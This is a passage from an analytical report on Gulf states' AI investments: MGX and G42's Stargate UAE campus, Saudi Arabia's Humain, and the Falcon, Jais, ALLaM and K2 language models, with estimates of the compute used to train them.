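G42 turned to Mubadala for help with MGX because, Alexander explains, AI had come to need more capital than a private company could provide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) traces the idea for MGX to 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. MGX has a mandate to invest in chips, data centres, models and the software built on them, and has bought stakes in several leading American AI companies.

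MGX wants more than $100 billion in assets under management. That total would include money invested for others, so it would not measure what Abu Dhabi had put in or earned. In August 2025 Business Recorder carried a Bloomberg report that MGX was considering raising up to $25 billion from outside investors, with Mubadala and G42 remaining its main backers. The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) reports that the first fund closed in July 2026 at $49 billion, above its $45 billion target, with investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. MGX plans to spend up to $10 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *MGX raises a $50bn AI fund and is already spending it*. At that pace the fund would last about five years.

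MGX is unusual among Gulf funds because it takes money from outside investors. Reddy, writing in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, quotes Bloomberg as saying that traditional Gulf sovereign wealth funds mostly invest their governments' money. The manager of a fund like MGX's normally charges investors a yearly fee and keeps part of any profit. Abu Dhabi can therefore earn money from its connections as well as its capital, since investors are partly paying for access to deals that come through Tahnoon's relationships.

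The investors also impose some discipline. A North American pension fund has no interest in an Emirati prince's prestige and will not invest in a second fund if the first one loses money. Money from other Gulf rulers or Abu Dhabi's own institutions would weaken that discipline, but MGX described its backers only as "elite and diverse", so it is unclear how much of the $49 billion came from such sources.

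### The campus and Stargate UAE

On 15 May 2025, at the presidential palace in Abu Dhabi, Mohamed bin Zayed and Donald Trump unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus. The plan was for 5 gigawatts of data centres on 10 square miles of desert, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. At full capacity the campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country uses now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Stargate UAE is the campus's first gigawatt and the only part with a named main user, OpenAI.

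The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that G42 will build the campus and American companies will help to operate it. TechGist Africa's *G42's Stargate UAE* says that OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will operate Stargate UAE and Nvidia will supply the chips. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of large data centres, says that G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. If so, G42 bears the risk that the chips lose their value before they have paid for themselves, unless OpenAI has signed a long lease.

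| | Stargate UAE (1 GW) | Rest of the campus (4 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Khazna, for G42 | G42 |
| Owner | G42 probably owns the chips | Several separate owners, including American partners |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | American companies, with G42 |
| Main users | OpenAI and its customers | American cloud companies and other approved providers |
| Stage reached | First 200 MW under construction in November 2026 | Talks with possible American tenants in October 2025 |

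The 2025 announcements specify who may use the campus but not how many megawatts each user gets. The U.S. Department of Commerce states that both governments reserve the computing power for "US hyperscalers" (American companies that run very large cloud services) and approved cloud providers. Reuters reported that month that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. If the campus were split the same way, G42's share would be one gigawatt, the size of Stargate UAE. This rough comparison suggests that even the Emirati-owned share would mostly serve an American company.

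Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has nevertheless said that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. The two statements are consistent if Emirati ministries use the campus as OpenAI's customers rather than running their own models there. OpenAI has been signing up such customers. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports agreements with the Abu Dhabi government, state investment institutions and energy companies. It also says that funds from the region were reportedly discussing taking part in OpenAI's next financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

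Abu Dhabi is OpenAI's landlord, its customer and, through MGX, one of its shareholders. Some of the rent G42 collects from OpenAI will be money that Emirati state bodies paid OpenAI for services or invested in its shares. Only the money OpenAI earns elsewhere and spends in Abu Dhabi is new income for the country.

Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September 2026 that the UAE was revising the campus plan because of Iranian attacks, and four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. The first phase is expected to continue at its current site, with better protection against air attacks. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

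### What was running by December 2026

OpenAI promised in May 2025 that the first 200 megawatts would go live in 2026. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) quotes Al Mubarak's December 2025 statement that this first phase would be ready in the third quarter, and reports more than 5,000 workers on the site. By June 2026 the target had become "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*. In late October the first phase had not yet opened.

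On 18 November, Epoch AI listed the site as under construction, with no computing power running. It projected that two 100-megawatt buildings would start up around 1 December, but the latest satellite image behind that forecast was a year old, and a start-up might not be visible from outside. The safest reading is that Stargate UAE missed its third-quarter date and that, by early December, nobody had publicly confirmed that any of the promised 200 megawatts was running. The UAE Embassy promises a larger figure, 500 megawatts in 2026, which may include other buildings. It also reports that the ambassador confirmed in May that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived.

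A delay of a few months in a year of missile attacks does not show that the plans were unrealistic. Given Jones's account of Gulf officials who expected to be the first to reform schools overnight, one would have expected worse. The larger promises are a harder test of the planning. Epoch's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, at a cost of about $38 billion, compared with $30 billion in the Reuters report. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* quoted a G42 executive in October 2025 who could report only "deep discussions" with American companies about the other four gigawatts.

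### A family project or a business?

The strongest evidence that Emirati AI is a family project is Tahnoon's chairmanships. They make him regulator, builder and investor at once, which an ordinary industrial policy would not need and most governments would treat as a conflict of interest. Emirati AI depends on him personally, and so do some of its foreign partnerships. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called him "a dear personal friend" in a post that The National (2025) quoted.

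Yet if the princes were competing, different brothers would probably run separate AI companies, whereas G42 and MGX have the same chairman and jointly own Khazna. The transfer of ADQ hints more at competition, because a large fund passed from the president's brother to the president's son, Khaled, while the AI companies stayed with the brother. The president may be balancing the two men, or he may have wanted fewer overlapping funds. The first explanation would become much more plausible if G42 or MGX later moved to Khaled without an obvious business reason.

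Abu Dhabi's approach to building Stargate UAE looks commercial. G42 found a paying tenant before it built, and started with two buildings instead of fifty. Professional managers run the companies from day to day, much as in the efficient state firms Hertog described. The first gigawatt also carries the name of an American company's project, which would be an odd choice if the rulers' main aim were national pride. If G42 does sell shares to Americans, foreign involvement will become still more visible, although a minority sale would leave Tahnoon in charge.

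Publicity is harder to interpret. Al Mubarak told an investors' summit that the steelwork already weighed one and a half times as much as the Eiffel Tower. Developers everywhere advertise the size of what they build, but the comparison also sounds like a boast for national television, and a ruler could use it to seek both tenants and applause.

As expected, surveillance explains little of why Abu Dhabi is building Stargate UAE. G42 is testing a system that would show American partners, in real time, who is using American chips in its data centres, which would make those centres a poor place for a security service's secret work. The wider network may be different. Reuters reports that officials are considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, including the military's, so the Emirati state evidently expects to use some of the capacity itself.

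Outsiders can hardly test whether the companies serve the other two purposes, rewarding the elite and providing income for citizens, without seeing Khazna's construction contracts and G42's dividends. Even if G42 is very profitable, it might add more to Tahnoon's fortune than to the public budget.

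## Humain and the Saudi crown prince

Mohammed bin Salman announced Humain on 12 May 2025, the day before Donald Trump landed in Riyadh. He chairs both the company and the PIF, which set it up. The PIF's press release, *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), promised "a unified operating company" for all of AI. Humain would bring together the kingdom's scattered data-centre projects, buy the hardware, and sell AI services at home and abroad.

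FTI Consulting, which distributes material for the PIF in the United States, emailed the release to a contact who was preparing for Trump's visit. The intended audience evidently included foreigners, which fits an effort to raise income better than an effort to win approval at home. But American law requires such agents to file only what they distribute in the United States, so the filing doesn't show how the state presented Humain to Saudis.

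### Aramco's model, applied to computing

Semafor reported in August 2025 that Humain was formed by a merger between Aramco Digital, the oil company's technology arm, and the Saudi Company for AI, which the PIF had created in 2021. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran Aramco Digital. ALLaM, the Arabic language model that Humain offers, came from the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA). The merger with Aramco Digital was probably less complete than it sounded, because Aramco was still due to hand over AI and computing assets more than a year later.

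Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia creates future AI powerhouse called Humain* lists four layers in Humain's plan: infrastructure, cloud, data and models, and applications. The company would own buildings and chips, rent out computing power, train models and sell products that use them. It already has a chatbot, a laptop and an operating system for offices.

Aramco works in much the same way as Humain. It pumps oil, refines it, makes chemicals from it and sells fuel, so it can earn a margin at each stage and has an outlet for its crude. Humain could likewise run its own models on computers that no tenant has rented.

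Humain differs from Aramco in how it gets its scarce resource. Aramco's oil lies under Saudi soil, whereas Humain has to buy chips from American companies with Washington's permission. Saudi Arabia contributes energy, land and quick building permits. According to Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*, the Saudis believe these will let them run AI software for 30 per cent less than it costs in the United States.

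Even free electricity would cut the total cost of a gigawatt data centre by much less than 30 per cent. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, running one all year would use about $440 million of electricity. Epoch AI estimated that building one in Abu Dhabi would cost about $38 billion, most of which buys equipment that wears out or becomes outdated within years.

### Targets and delivery

In 2025 Amin gave the Financial Times his first targets, which EnterpriseAM summarises as 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and 6.6 gigawatts by 2034, for about $77 billion. Humain now aims for 3 gigawatts by 2030, according to the press release in Abdel Azim (2026), *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. It also wants to supply 6 per cent of the world's AI computing power by 2034.

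In November 2025 Humain announced a plan to install up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years, and that same month it received an American licence for up to 35,000. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes a smaller order of about 27,000 chips. At 84 megawatts, that is roughly 3.1 kilowatts for each chip and the equipment around it. At that rate 600,000 chips would need almost 1.9 gigawatts, so Humain would have to reach its original 2030 target by the end of 2028.

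Humain's first deadlines fell in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Saudi's Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025) reported that the company had broken ground on data centres in Riyadh and Dammam and expected to open both in the second quarter of 2026, with up to 100 megawatts each. It is unclear whether they opened on schedule.

*Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (Le Maistre, 2026) credits Humain with moving quickly from a slide presentation to launched services. By August 2025, Humain and Groq, an American chip company, were running trained AI models in Saudi Arabia for users in more than 130 countries.

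Hancock (2026), in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*, cites official Saudi data showing that all the data centres in the kingdom had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026. Even if Humain had owned all of them, it would have had only a quarter of the capacity it originally targeted for 2030 and less than a sixth of its new target.

Most of the larger projects are at an early stage. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that building has begun at Oxagon, the industrial part of the planned city of Neom. Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026) reported in August that the contractor Al-Moammar will build 250 megawatts of capacity, up from 50 in its first contract. Humain was still inviting bids for a centre in Riyadh in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI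 data centre* (2026). The biggest project, a 6-gigawatt campus, has an infrastructure contractor, but MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) describes the deal as "early contractor involvement", in which the builder helps with planning before the main construction starts.

| Project | Capacity | Planned opening | Stage in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Riyadh and Dammam centres | Up to 100 MW each | Second quarter of 2026 | Unclear |
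| New Nvidia order | Up to 84 MW | In stages from late 2026 | Planned |
| Al-Moammar contract | 250 MW | In phases | Contract enlarged in August |
| Oxagon | First 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW | Late 2027 or 2028 | Under construction |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 | — | Out to tender |
| Centre for xAI | 500 MW | — | Deal announced in November 2025 |
| Riyadh campus | 6 GW | — | Early planning with a contractor |

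Adding up the rows would overstate the total, because chips listed in one row may go into buildings listed in another. Humain could still reach 3 gigawatts by 2030, but it would have to build much faster than it has so far. Abu Dhabi was close to finishing 200 megawatts at a single site when Humain started on its first 100 megawatts at Oxagon.

### Who will rent the computers

Humain's largest named tenant is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The two companies announced their 500-megawatt data centre in November 2025, during Mohammed bin Salman's first visit to the United States since 2018. Nvidia will supply the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia's close ties with Musk had helped it bring the project to Saudi Arabia. During the same visit, Humain announced a plan with Amazon and Nvidia to put 150,000 chips in Riyadh.

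Two smaller tenants followed in October 2026. The Dutch cloud company Nebius signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer will take 50 megawatts of the new Nvidia capacity.

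Together with xAI, these tenants would use about 600 megawatts, a fifth of the 2030 target. The Amazon project could add roughly 470 megawatts if its chips need as much power as those in the latest order. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) treats the Nebius deal as proof that a major tenant will pay, but the deal is only a preliminary agreement and so is weaker evidence than that.

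Many of Humain's other partners are mainly selling to it. AMD agreed to a $10 billion deal for 500 megawatts of its chips over five years, and Qualcomm agreed to a deal for 200 megawatts. These deals show that Humain can find alternatives to Nvidia, though both suppliers are American, but they aren't evidence of demand for renting the computers.

Amin's account of demand is much more optimistic. He told Semafor in August 2025 that Humain had already sold all its capacity, including at centres still under construction. Semafor added that only about 1 per cent of Humain's customers for AI processing were in the kingdom. But the number of customers abroad is a poor measure of export income, because a foreign hobbyist who sends a few questions to a chatbot counts as much as a Saudi ministry with a large contract.

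Humain is also setting up a venture fund of at least $10 billion to attract tenants. Amin says it will back only companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments," he said. In Hancock's article, Soliman calls this "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". The fund may well fill data centres, but, as with OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, tenants would be paying some of their rent with the landlord's own investment.

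### Looking for other people's money

Amin's figure of $77 billion for 6.6 gigawatts comes to $11.7 million a megawatt, which is probably far too little to include the chips. Construction alone would cost about $10 million a megawatt at the Riyadh centre out to tender. At the cost per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Abu Dhabi, 3 gigawatts would cost around $114 billion. Humain could spend much less if tenants bring their own chips. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, cited by Hancock, puts the cost of AI and cloud expansion across the kingdom at up to $42 billion by 2030, assuming that developers deliver about half of what they have announced. The firm expects $32 billion of that to be debt.

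The PIF wants its companies to ask it for less money. In October 2025 Amin said he aimed to list Humain's shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029, and in September 2026 he began hiring people to prepare for the listing, as Martin reports in *HUMAIN prepares to go public* (2026). Humain had not yet set a firm date or size for the offering, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Kurt Davis of Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that if Humain listed in 2029, the public would be investing in the middle of construction, with most of the spending still to come.

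Aramco's share sale is a reason to doubt the timetable for Humain's listing. Mohammed bin Salman raised the idea of selling Aramco shares in 2016, and foreign stock exchanges competed for the listing, but the company did not sell any until December 2019, when it sold 1.5 per cent in Riyadh only. If Humain lists in New York, it will have to publish audited accounts, and investors will want to know how much of its revenue comes from Saudi state bodies. A ruler who valued the company mainly for prestige would have good reason to avoid such disclosure.

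Aramco became Humain's first new shareholder when it bought 49 per cent of the company, leaving the PIF with 51 per cent. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reports that Aramco completed the purchase on 1 November 2026, under an agreement announced in October 2025. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets. The cash goes to Humain rather than the PIF, so the company has new capital to spend.

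It spreads very little risk, however. The Saudi state and the PIF own about 98 per cent of Aramco, which leaves private investors with an indirect stake in Humain of roughly 1 per cent. When the parties announced their agreement in 2025, Yasir Al-Rumayyan was both governor of the PIF and chairman of Aramco. A long fall in oil prices would reduce Aramco's profits and the dividends it pays to the PIF, so both shareholders could run short of money for Humain at the same time.

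The $2.6 billion could otherwise have gone into oil projects or to the treasury as dividends. It equals only about 4 per cent of the Saudi budget deficit expected for 2026, so its loss would make little difference to the treasury this year. Still, a plan to reduce the kingdom's dependence on oil now relies more directly on the oil company.

Unlike the PIF, Aramco has long experience of running large industrial plants, plans to use Humain's services in its own operations, and is a listed company with outside shareholders, though few. Humain could become a sound business if Aramco protects its managers as Saudi rulers protected SABIC's.

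A week after the sale, Humain arranged to borrow up to $667 million from another state body, the National Infrastructure Fund. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the economy minister chairs the fund. According to CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026), up to $293 million will pay for chips that need about 25 megawatts. Up to $373 million will pay for substations, power lines and grid connections that could support a gigawatt.

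Starting with the grid makes sense because power connections take a long time to build. It is also a bet on demand, since the connections could serve 40 times as much computing as the chip loan will pay for. Nexithon Technologies argues that lenders are relying on Humain's owners rather than on signed customers. That seems right, since few tenants have made firm public commitments.

Most of the new money announced so far has therefore come from parts of the Saudi state. Private money may follow, as Humain was seeking investors for a $2.5 billion data-centre fund in September and has signed an agreement with the data-centre developer AirTrunk for an initial $3 billion campus.

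### Rivalry with Abu Dhabi

G42 is seven years older than Humain, and the Saudi company can be seen as a response to it. If Humain meets its goal for 2034, it will be the world's third-largest provider of AI computing, after the United States and China. Abu Dhabi has similar ambitions, which makes the two rivals for third place. The two countries already compete for business in other fields. Since 2024 Saudi Arabia has barred most foreign companies from government contracts unless they base their regional headquarters in the kingdom, which puts pressure on firms to leave Dubai.

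The timing of the AI announcements is weaker evidence of rivalry. Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain three days before Abu Dhabi unveiled its campus, but both governments were preparing for the same tour by Trump, and neither could have designed its project in three days. Humain's higher target for 2030 can also be explained without rivalry, since the company had just gained a new shareholder with cash and computing assets.

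Saudi Arabia had reasons to build Humain besides rivalry with the UAE, including its budget deficit and its need for new exports. Rivalry is probably a better explanation for why the two countries duplicate each other's work. Each is paying for its own Arabic models, gigawatt campus and AI investment fund, although they could have shared some of these. Qatar followed in December 2025, when its sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company called Qai.

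Relations between Riyadh and Abu Dhabi worsened that same month, when the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen bombed what it called an Emirati arms shipment. Even so, their competition in AI looks like a contest for tenants, status and American favour rather than an arms race. The rivalry could help Washington, because terms that one government accepts become a model for the other. Soliman thinks Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement with Washington like G42's. But the rivalry can also push the United States to concede more, since each country will soon want anything Washington grants the other.

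### One company under one prince

Saudi Arabia has put data centres, models and venture investment into a single national company, Humain, whereas Tahnoon bin Zayed runs Abu Dhabi's AI work through several bodies. Power is about equally concentrated in both countries. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both Humain and the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which makes AI policy.

The two chairmen differ in rank. Tahnoon's brother could replace him, whereas only the king stands above Mohammed bin Salman, and the king is his father. American negotiators can expect the crown prince's promises to hold for as long as he rules, and he can trade conditions on chips against oil policy or arms purchases without first persuading a more senior relative. He would also find it harder to blame anyone else if Humain failed, which might make him slower than an ordinary investor to close a loss-making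 part of the company.

Humain provides little support for the idea that AI strengthens one prince against his relatives. It combined businesses that already belonged to institutions Mohammed bin Salman controlled, and no known rival lost an AI company in the process. The idea is more plausible in Abu Dhabi.

The two companies also have different owners. G42 already has American investors, and Hancock cites a Bloomberg report that its executives have held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. Humain's only owners are the PIF and Aramco. American shareholders with board seats could learn much about who uses G42's computers. At Humain, Washington would have to get that information through licence conditions, inspections and the American companies that work there.

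## Falcon, K2, Jais and ALLaM: what the models show about ambition

G42 and Humain build data centres mostly for tenants, so their plans depend heavily on what American companies want. The language models are better evidence of the rulers' own aims, because no tenant asked for them and the two states chose how large to make them, which languages to favour and whether to give them away.

### Two makers in one emirate

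The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, was founded in 2020. Al Bayan describes it as the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body. TII also works on cryptography, robotics and quantum computing.

The emirate's other model-maker is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). Abu Dhabi founded it in 2019, and according to Alexander it was then the world's first graduate-level university for the field. Abu Dhabi pays for it, though no public budget shows how much. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, chairs its board. Its president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University, and most of its professors also came from abroad. Graduate students get free tuition and a stipend. They come from dozens of countries, and Emiratis are a minority.

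The university says most of its graduates stay in the UAE. If so, it is a good source of recruits for companies like G42, but it does much less to get citizens into jobs. The university also advertises that it ranks among the world's top ten for AI in CSRankings, a list based on papers at leading conferences. Past papers count toward a professor's current employer, so a rich university can rise quickly by hiring.

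In May 2025 MBZUAI set up the Institute of Foundation Models to build its K2 models. *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris.

Abu Dhabi pays two teams to train general-purpose models. A ruler who badly wanted a model that matched the world's best would probably have combined the teams' engineers and chips.

### Falcon gets smaller

The Gulf came closest to matching the world's leading models in September 2023, with Falcon 180B. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). TII trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud. TII called Falcon one of the three best language models in the world, along with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large. This was generous, since Falcon scored about 70 per cent on MMLU, a standard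 multiple-choice exam, while GPT-4 scored about 86.

Falcon was an open-weight model that anyone could download and run, but companies needed TII's permission to sell access to the 180B version. TII initially asked successful commercial users of an earlier version, with 40 billion parameters, for a 10 per cent royalty, but dropped the demand within days, apparently because it wanted users more than the money.

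TII has not tried anything as big since. The largest Falcon 3 model, from December 2024, had 10 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon-H1, from 2025, had 34 billion. Models of this size are useful for people who want to run them on their own machines, but they don't compete with the best models.

In October 2026 TII released three Arabic models. The main one, according to Aletihad, is Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model designed to understand the dialect, idioms and culture of the Emirates. Introducing it for TII in *Falcon-Emirati*, Alsuwaidi (2026) described it as a model that learns "the Dialect, the Culture, and the Nuance". Perhaps a million people speak that dialect natively, so the model seems more like a gift to citizens than a product with a large export market.

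### Arabic first: Jais and ALLaM

G42's research company Inception, MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras released the first version of Jais, named after the highest mountain in the UAE, in 2023. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on the latest version, gives the history of the models. The first generation had up to 30 billion parameters. The developers then adapted the American company Meta's Llama 2 to Arabic, and later trained Jais 2 from scratch with up to 70 billion parameters. For Jais 3 they started from MBZUAI's finished K2 Horizon models. They seem to have picked whichever starting point was convenient each time.

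The family's purpose has been much more consistent. Arafa (2026) reports in *Talking your language* that Jais can handle the dialects of 19 Arab countries as well as formal Arabic. Good Arabic text is scarce, and the team adapted K2 Horizon on a mixture that contained only about 19 per cent natural web text and literature, plus 38 per cent translated and synthetic Arabic.

The adaptation raised average scores on Arabic tests by 9 to 35 points, depending on the size of the model. *Jais 3* rates the largest version, with 375 billion parameters, as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in Arabic. The developers wrote some of the tests themselves and removed 5.3 per cent of the questions from existing tests. They had good reason to remove questions, since one official answer gave NATO 15 members. They published the discarded questions so that others can check the choices, but an outside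 evaluation would be more convincing.

Matching Claude Sonnet 5 is a good result for a model that anyone can download. But it also means an American model made for worldwide use already handles Arabic about as well as the Gulf's best specialized Arabic model, so the case for a national model has to rest on dialects, price and control.

Saudi Arabia's ALLaM is a similar project with fewer releases. Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024), of the Saudi data authority SDAIA, describe it in *ALLaM*. They added Arabic words to an existing model's vocabulary and continued its training on a mixture of Arabic and English, so that it learned Arabic without losing its English. They reported the best results at the time on several Arabic tests. Their largest version, with 70 billion parameters, also started from Llama 2.

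*Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ALLaM was trained on more than 3 trillion tokens, which 400 experts and 160 government organisations helped to compile. Humain, the crown prince's company, used a 34-billion-parameter version for its chatbot. In 2025 Humain also agreed with xAI to offer its Grok models across Saudi Arabia, so it evidently doesn't expect ALLaM to meet every need.

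### K2, with and without Qwen

In September 2025 MBZUAI released K2 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters that works through problems step by step. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, a 2026 analysis of the region's AI strategies, notes that the university, in partnership with G42 and Cerebras, built it on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developers trained Qwen further on worked solutions, then rewarded it for correct answers. This cost far less than training a model from scratch would have, because Alibaba had already paid for the initial training.

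MBZUAI announced that K2 Think rivalled much larger models. Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed this within days. They found about half the problems from one of the mathematics tests in the training data, and objected that K2 Think could choose the best of several answers while its competitors had one attempt.

G42 put its name to a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, even though it had given up its Chinese suppliers to get American chips. The risk was limited, because Alibaba can't take back a model that someone has already downloaded. But the choice suggests that the government was not set on independent capability, since it would then have wanted its own base from the start.

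MBZUAI did have its own base model. It had trained an earlier K2 with 65 billion parameters from scratch, according to the references in *K2-V2* (2025), and followed it with the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2. In January 2026 the university moved K2 Think from Qwen, a Chinese model, to K2-V2. The switch is evidence that somebody in Abu Dhabi cared about the base model, whether for security, for reputation or because using a Chinese one had become embarrassing.

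K2 Horizon followed in September 2026. *K2-Horizon* (2026), its technical report, describes six models trained from scratch, the largest with 375 billion parameters. MBZUAI released them under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use. Along with the weights, it published the training code, logs, 380 intermediate versions and 21.6 terabytes of training data. Cornelißen noted that the promised data was missing on launch day, but it was available by November.

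Chinese work remains important to K2 Horizon. Three of the smaller models copy the main dimensions of Qwen3 models. Two other Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 (unrelated to K2), generated most of the examples for the last stage of training. Training on another model's answers is a quick way to approach that model's level, though usually a poor way to surpass it.

### K2 Horizon against its competitors

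The table uses scores from *K2-Horizon*, which compares the largest model with four open-weight models and three closed ones (available only through their makers). Higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | Best open-weight competitor | Best closed competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified (long tasks with software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 (GLM-5.2) | 71.6 (Claude Sonnet 5) |
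| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a computer's command line) | 70.2 | 77.9 (GLM-5.2) | 80.9 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 (GLM-5.2) | 41.3 (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| CritPt (research problems in physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 (GLM-5.2) | 22.9 (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| AA-Omniscience (avoiding false answers) | 74.7 | 81.6 (MiniMax M3) | 60.6 (Claude Sonnet 5) |

K2 Horizon came first among the open-weight models on two of the 18 measures and second on eight. That is a strong result for a university, and the model is smaller than most of those it beat. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it an overall score of 47, 30 points above the previous K2, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026).

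The choice of competitors makes K2 Horizon look stronger than it is, though. The comparison leaves out Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two models that helped to train it. The three closed models were not their makers' best either. OpenAI began to release a stronger one, GPT-6 Astra, on the day K2 Horizon came out, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). K2 Horizon trails furthest in difficult science, where it scored less than half as much as GLM-5.2, a free Chinese model. So K2 Horizon is a good open-weight model but well behind the frontier.

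### How much computing went into them

Test scores show how good a model is. The computing spent on training it is a better guide to how hard its makers were trying. A standard rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

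K2 Horizon 375B needs one correction. It is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so only 23.6 billion of its parameters do any work on a given token. It trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, followed by 1.9 trillion of more carefully selected text:

6 × 23.6 billion × 17.0 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The companies with the best models no longer publish these figures. The last one close to the frontier to disclose both was Meta, for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024:

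6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Meta thus used about 16 times as much computing two years earlier. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about 200 times as many as K2 Horizon 375B.

| Model | Released | Parameters in use | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
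| Falcon-H1 34B | May 2025 | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | about 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Horizon 32B | September 2026 | 32 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Horizon 375B | September 2026 | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Abu Dhabi's largest training runs were about the same size in 2026 as in 2023, while those of the leading American companies grew many times over. The newest Emirati flagship model was trained with less computing than Falcon 180B.

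The sum excludes training steps that MBZUAI's engineers discarded. Training became unstable 40 times, and each time they went back to an earlier version of the model. The longest rollback lost 4,217 of 450,000 steps. Even if all 40 had been that long, the total would rise by less than 40 per cent, too little to affect a comparison with Grok 4.

A better objection is that the amount of computing used to train a model doesn't by itself determine how capable it is. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the best American models in December 2024 with DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the same formula, and Abu Dhabi might have hoped to do the same. But DeepSeek had a limited supply of chips, while Abu Dhabi's restraint looks more like a decision about money.

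Abu Dhabi is spending heavily on AI, but very little of that money goes to training its own models. Training the six K2 Horizon models took about 9.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total. If the university's Nvidia H200 chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, that would take about 6.5 million chip-hours and cost around $16 million at $2.50 an hour. Salaries, experiments and data would add a lot, but even ten times that sum would be less than half a per cent of the $38 billion that Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to cost.

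### Prestige, service or sovereignty?

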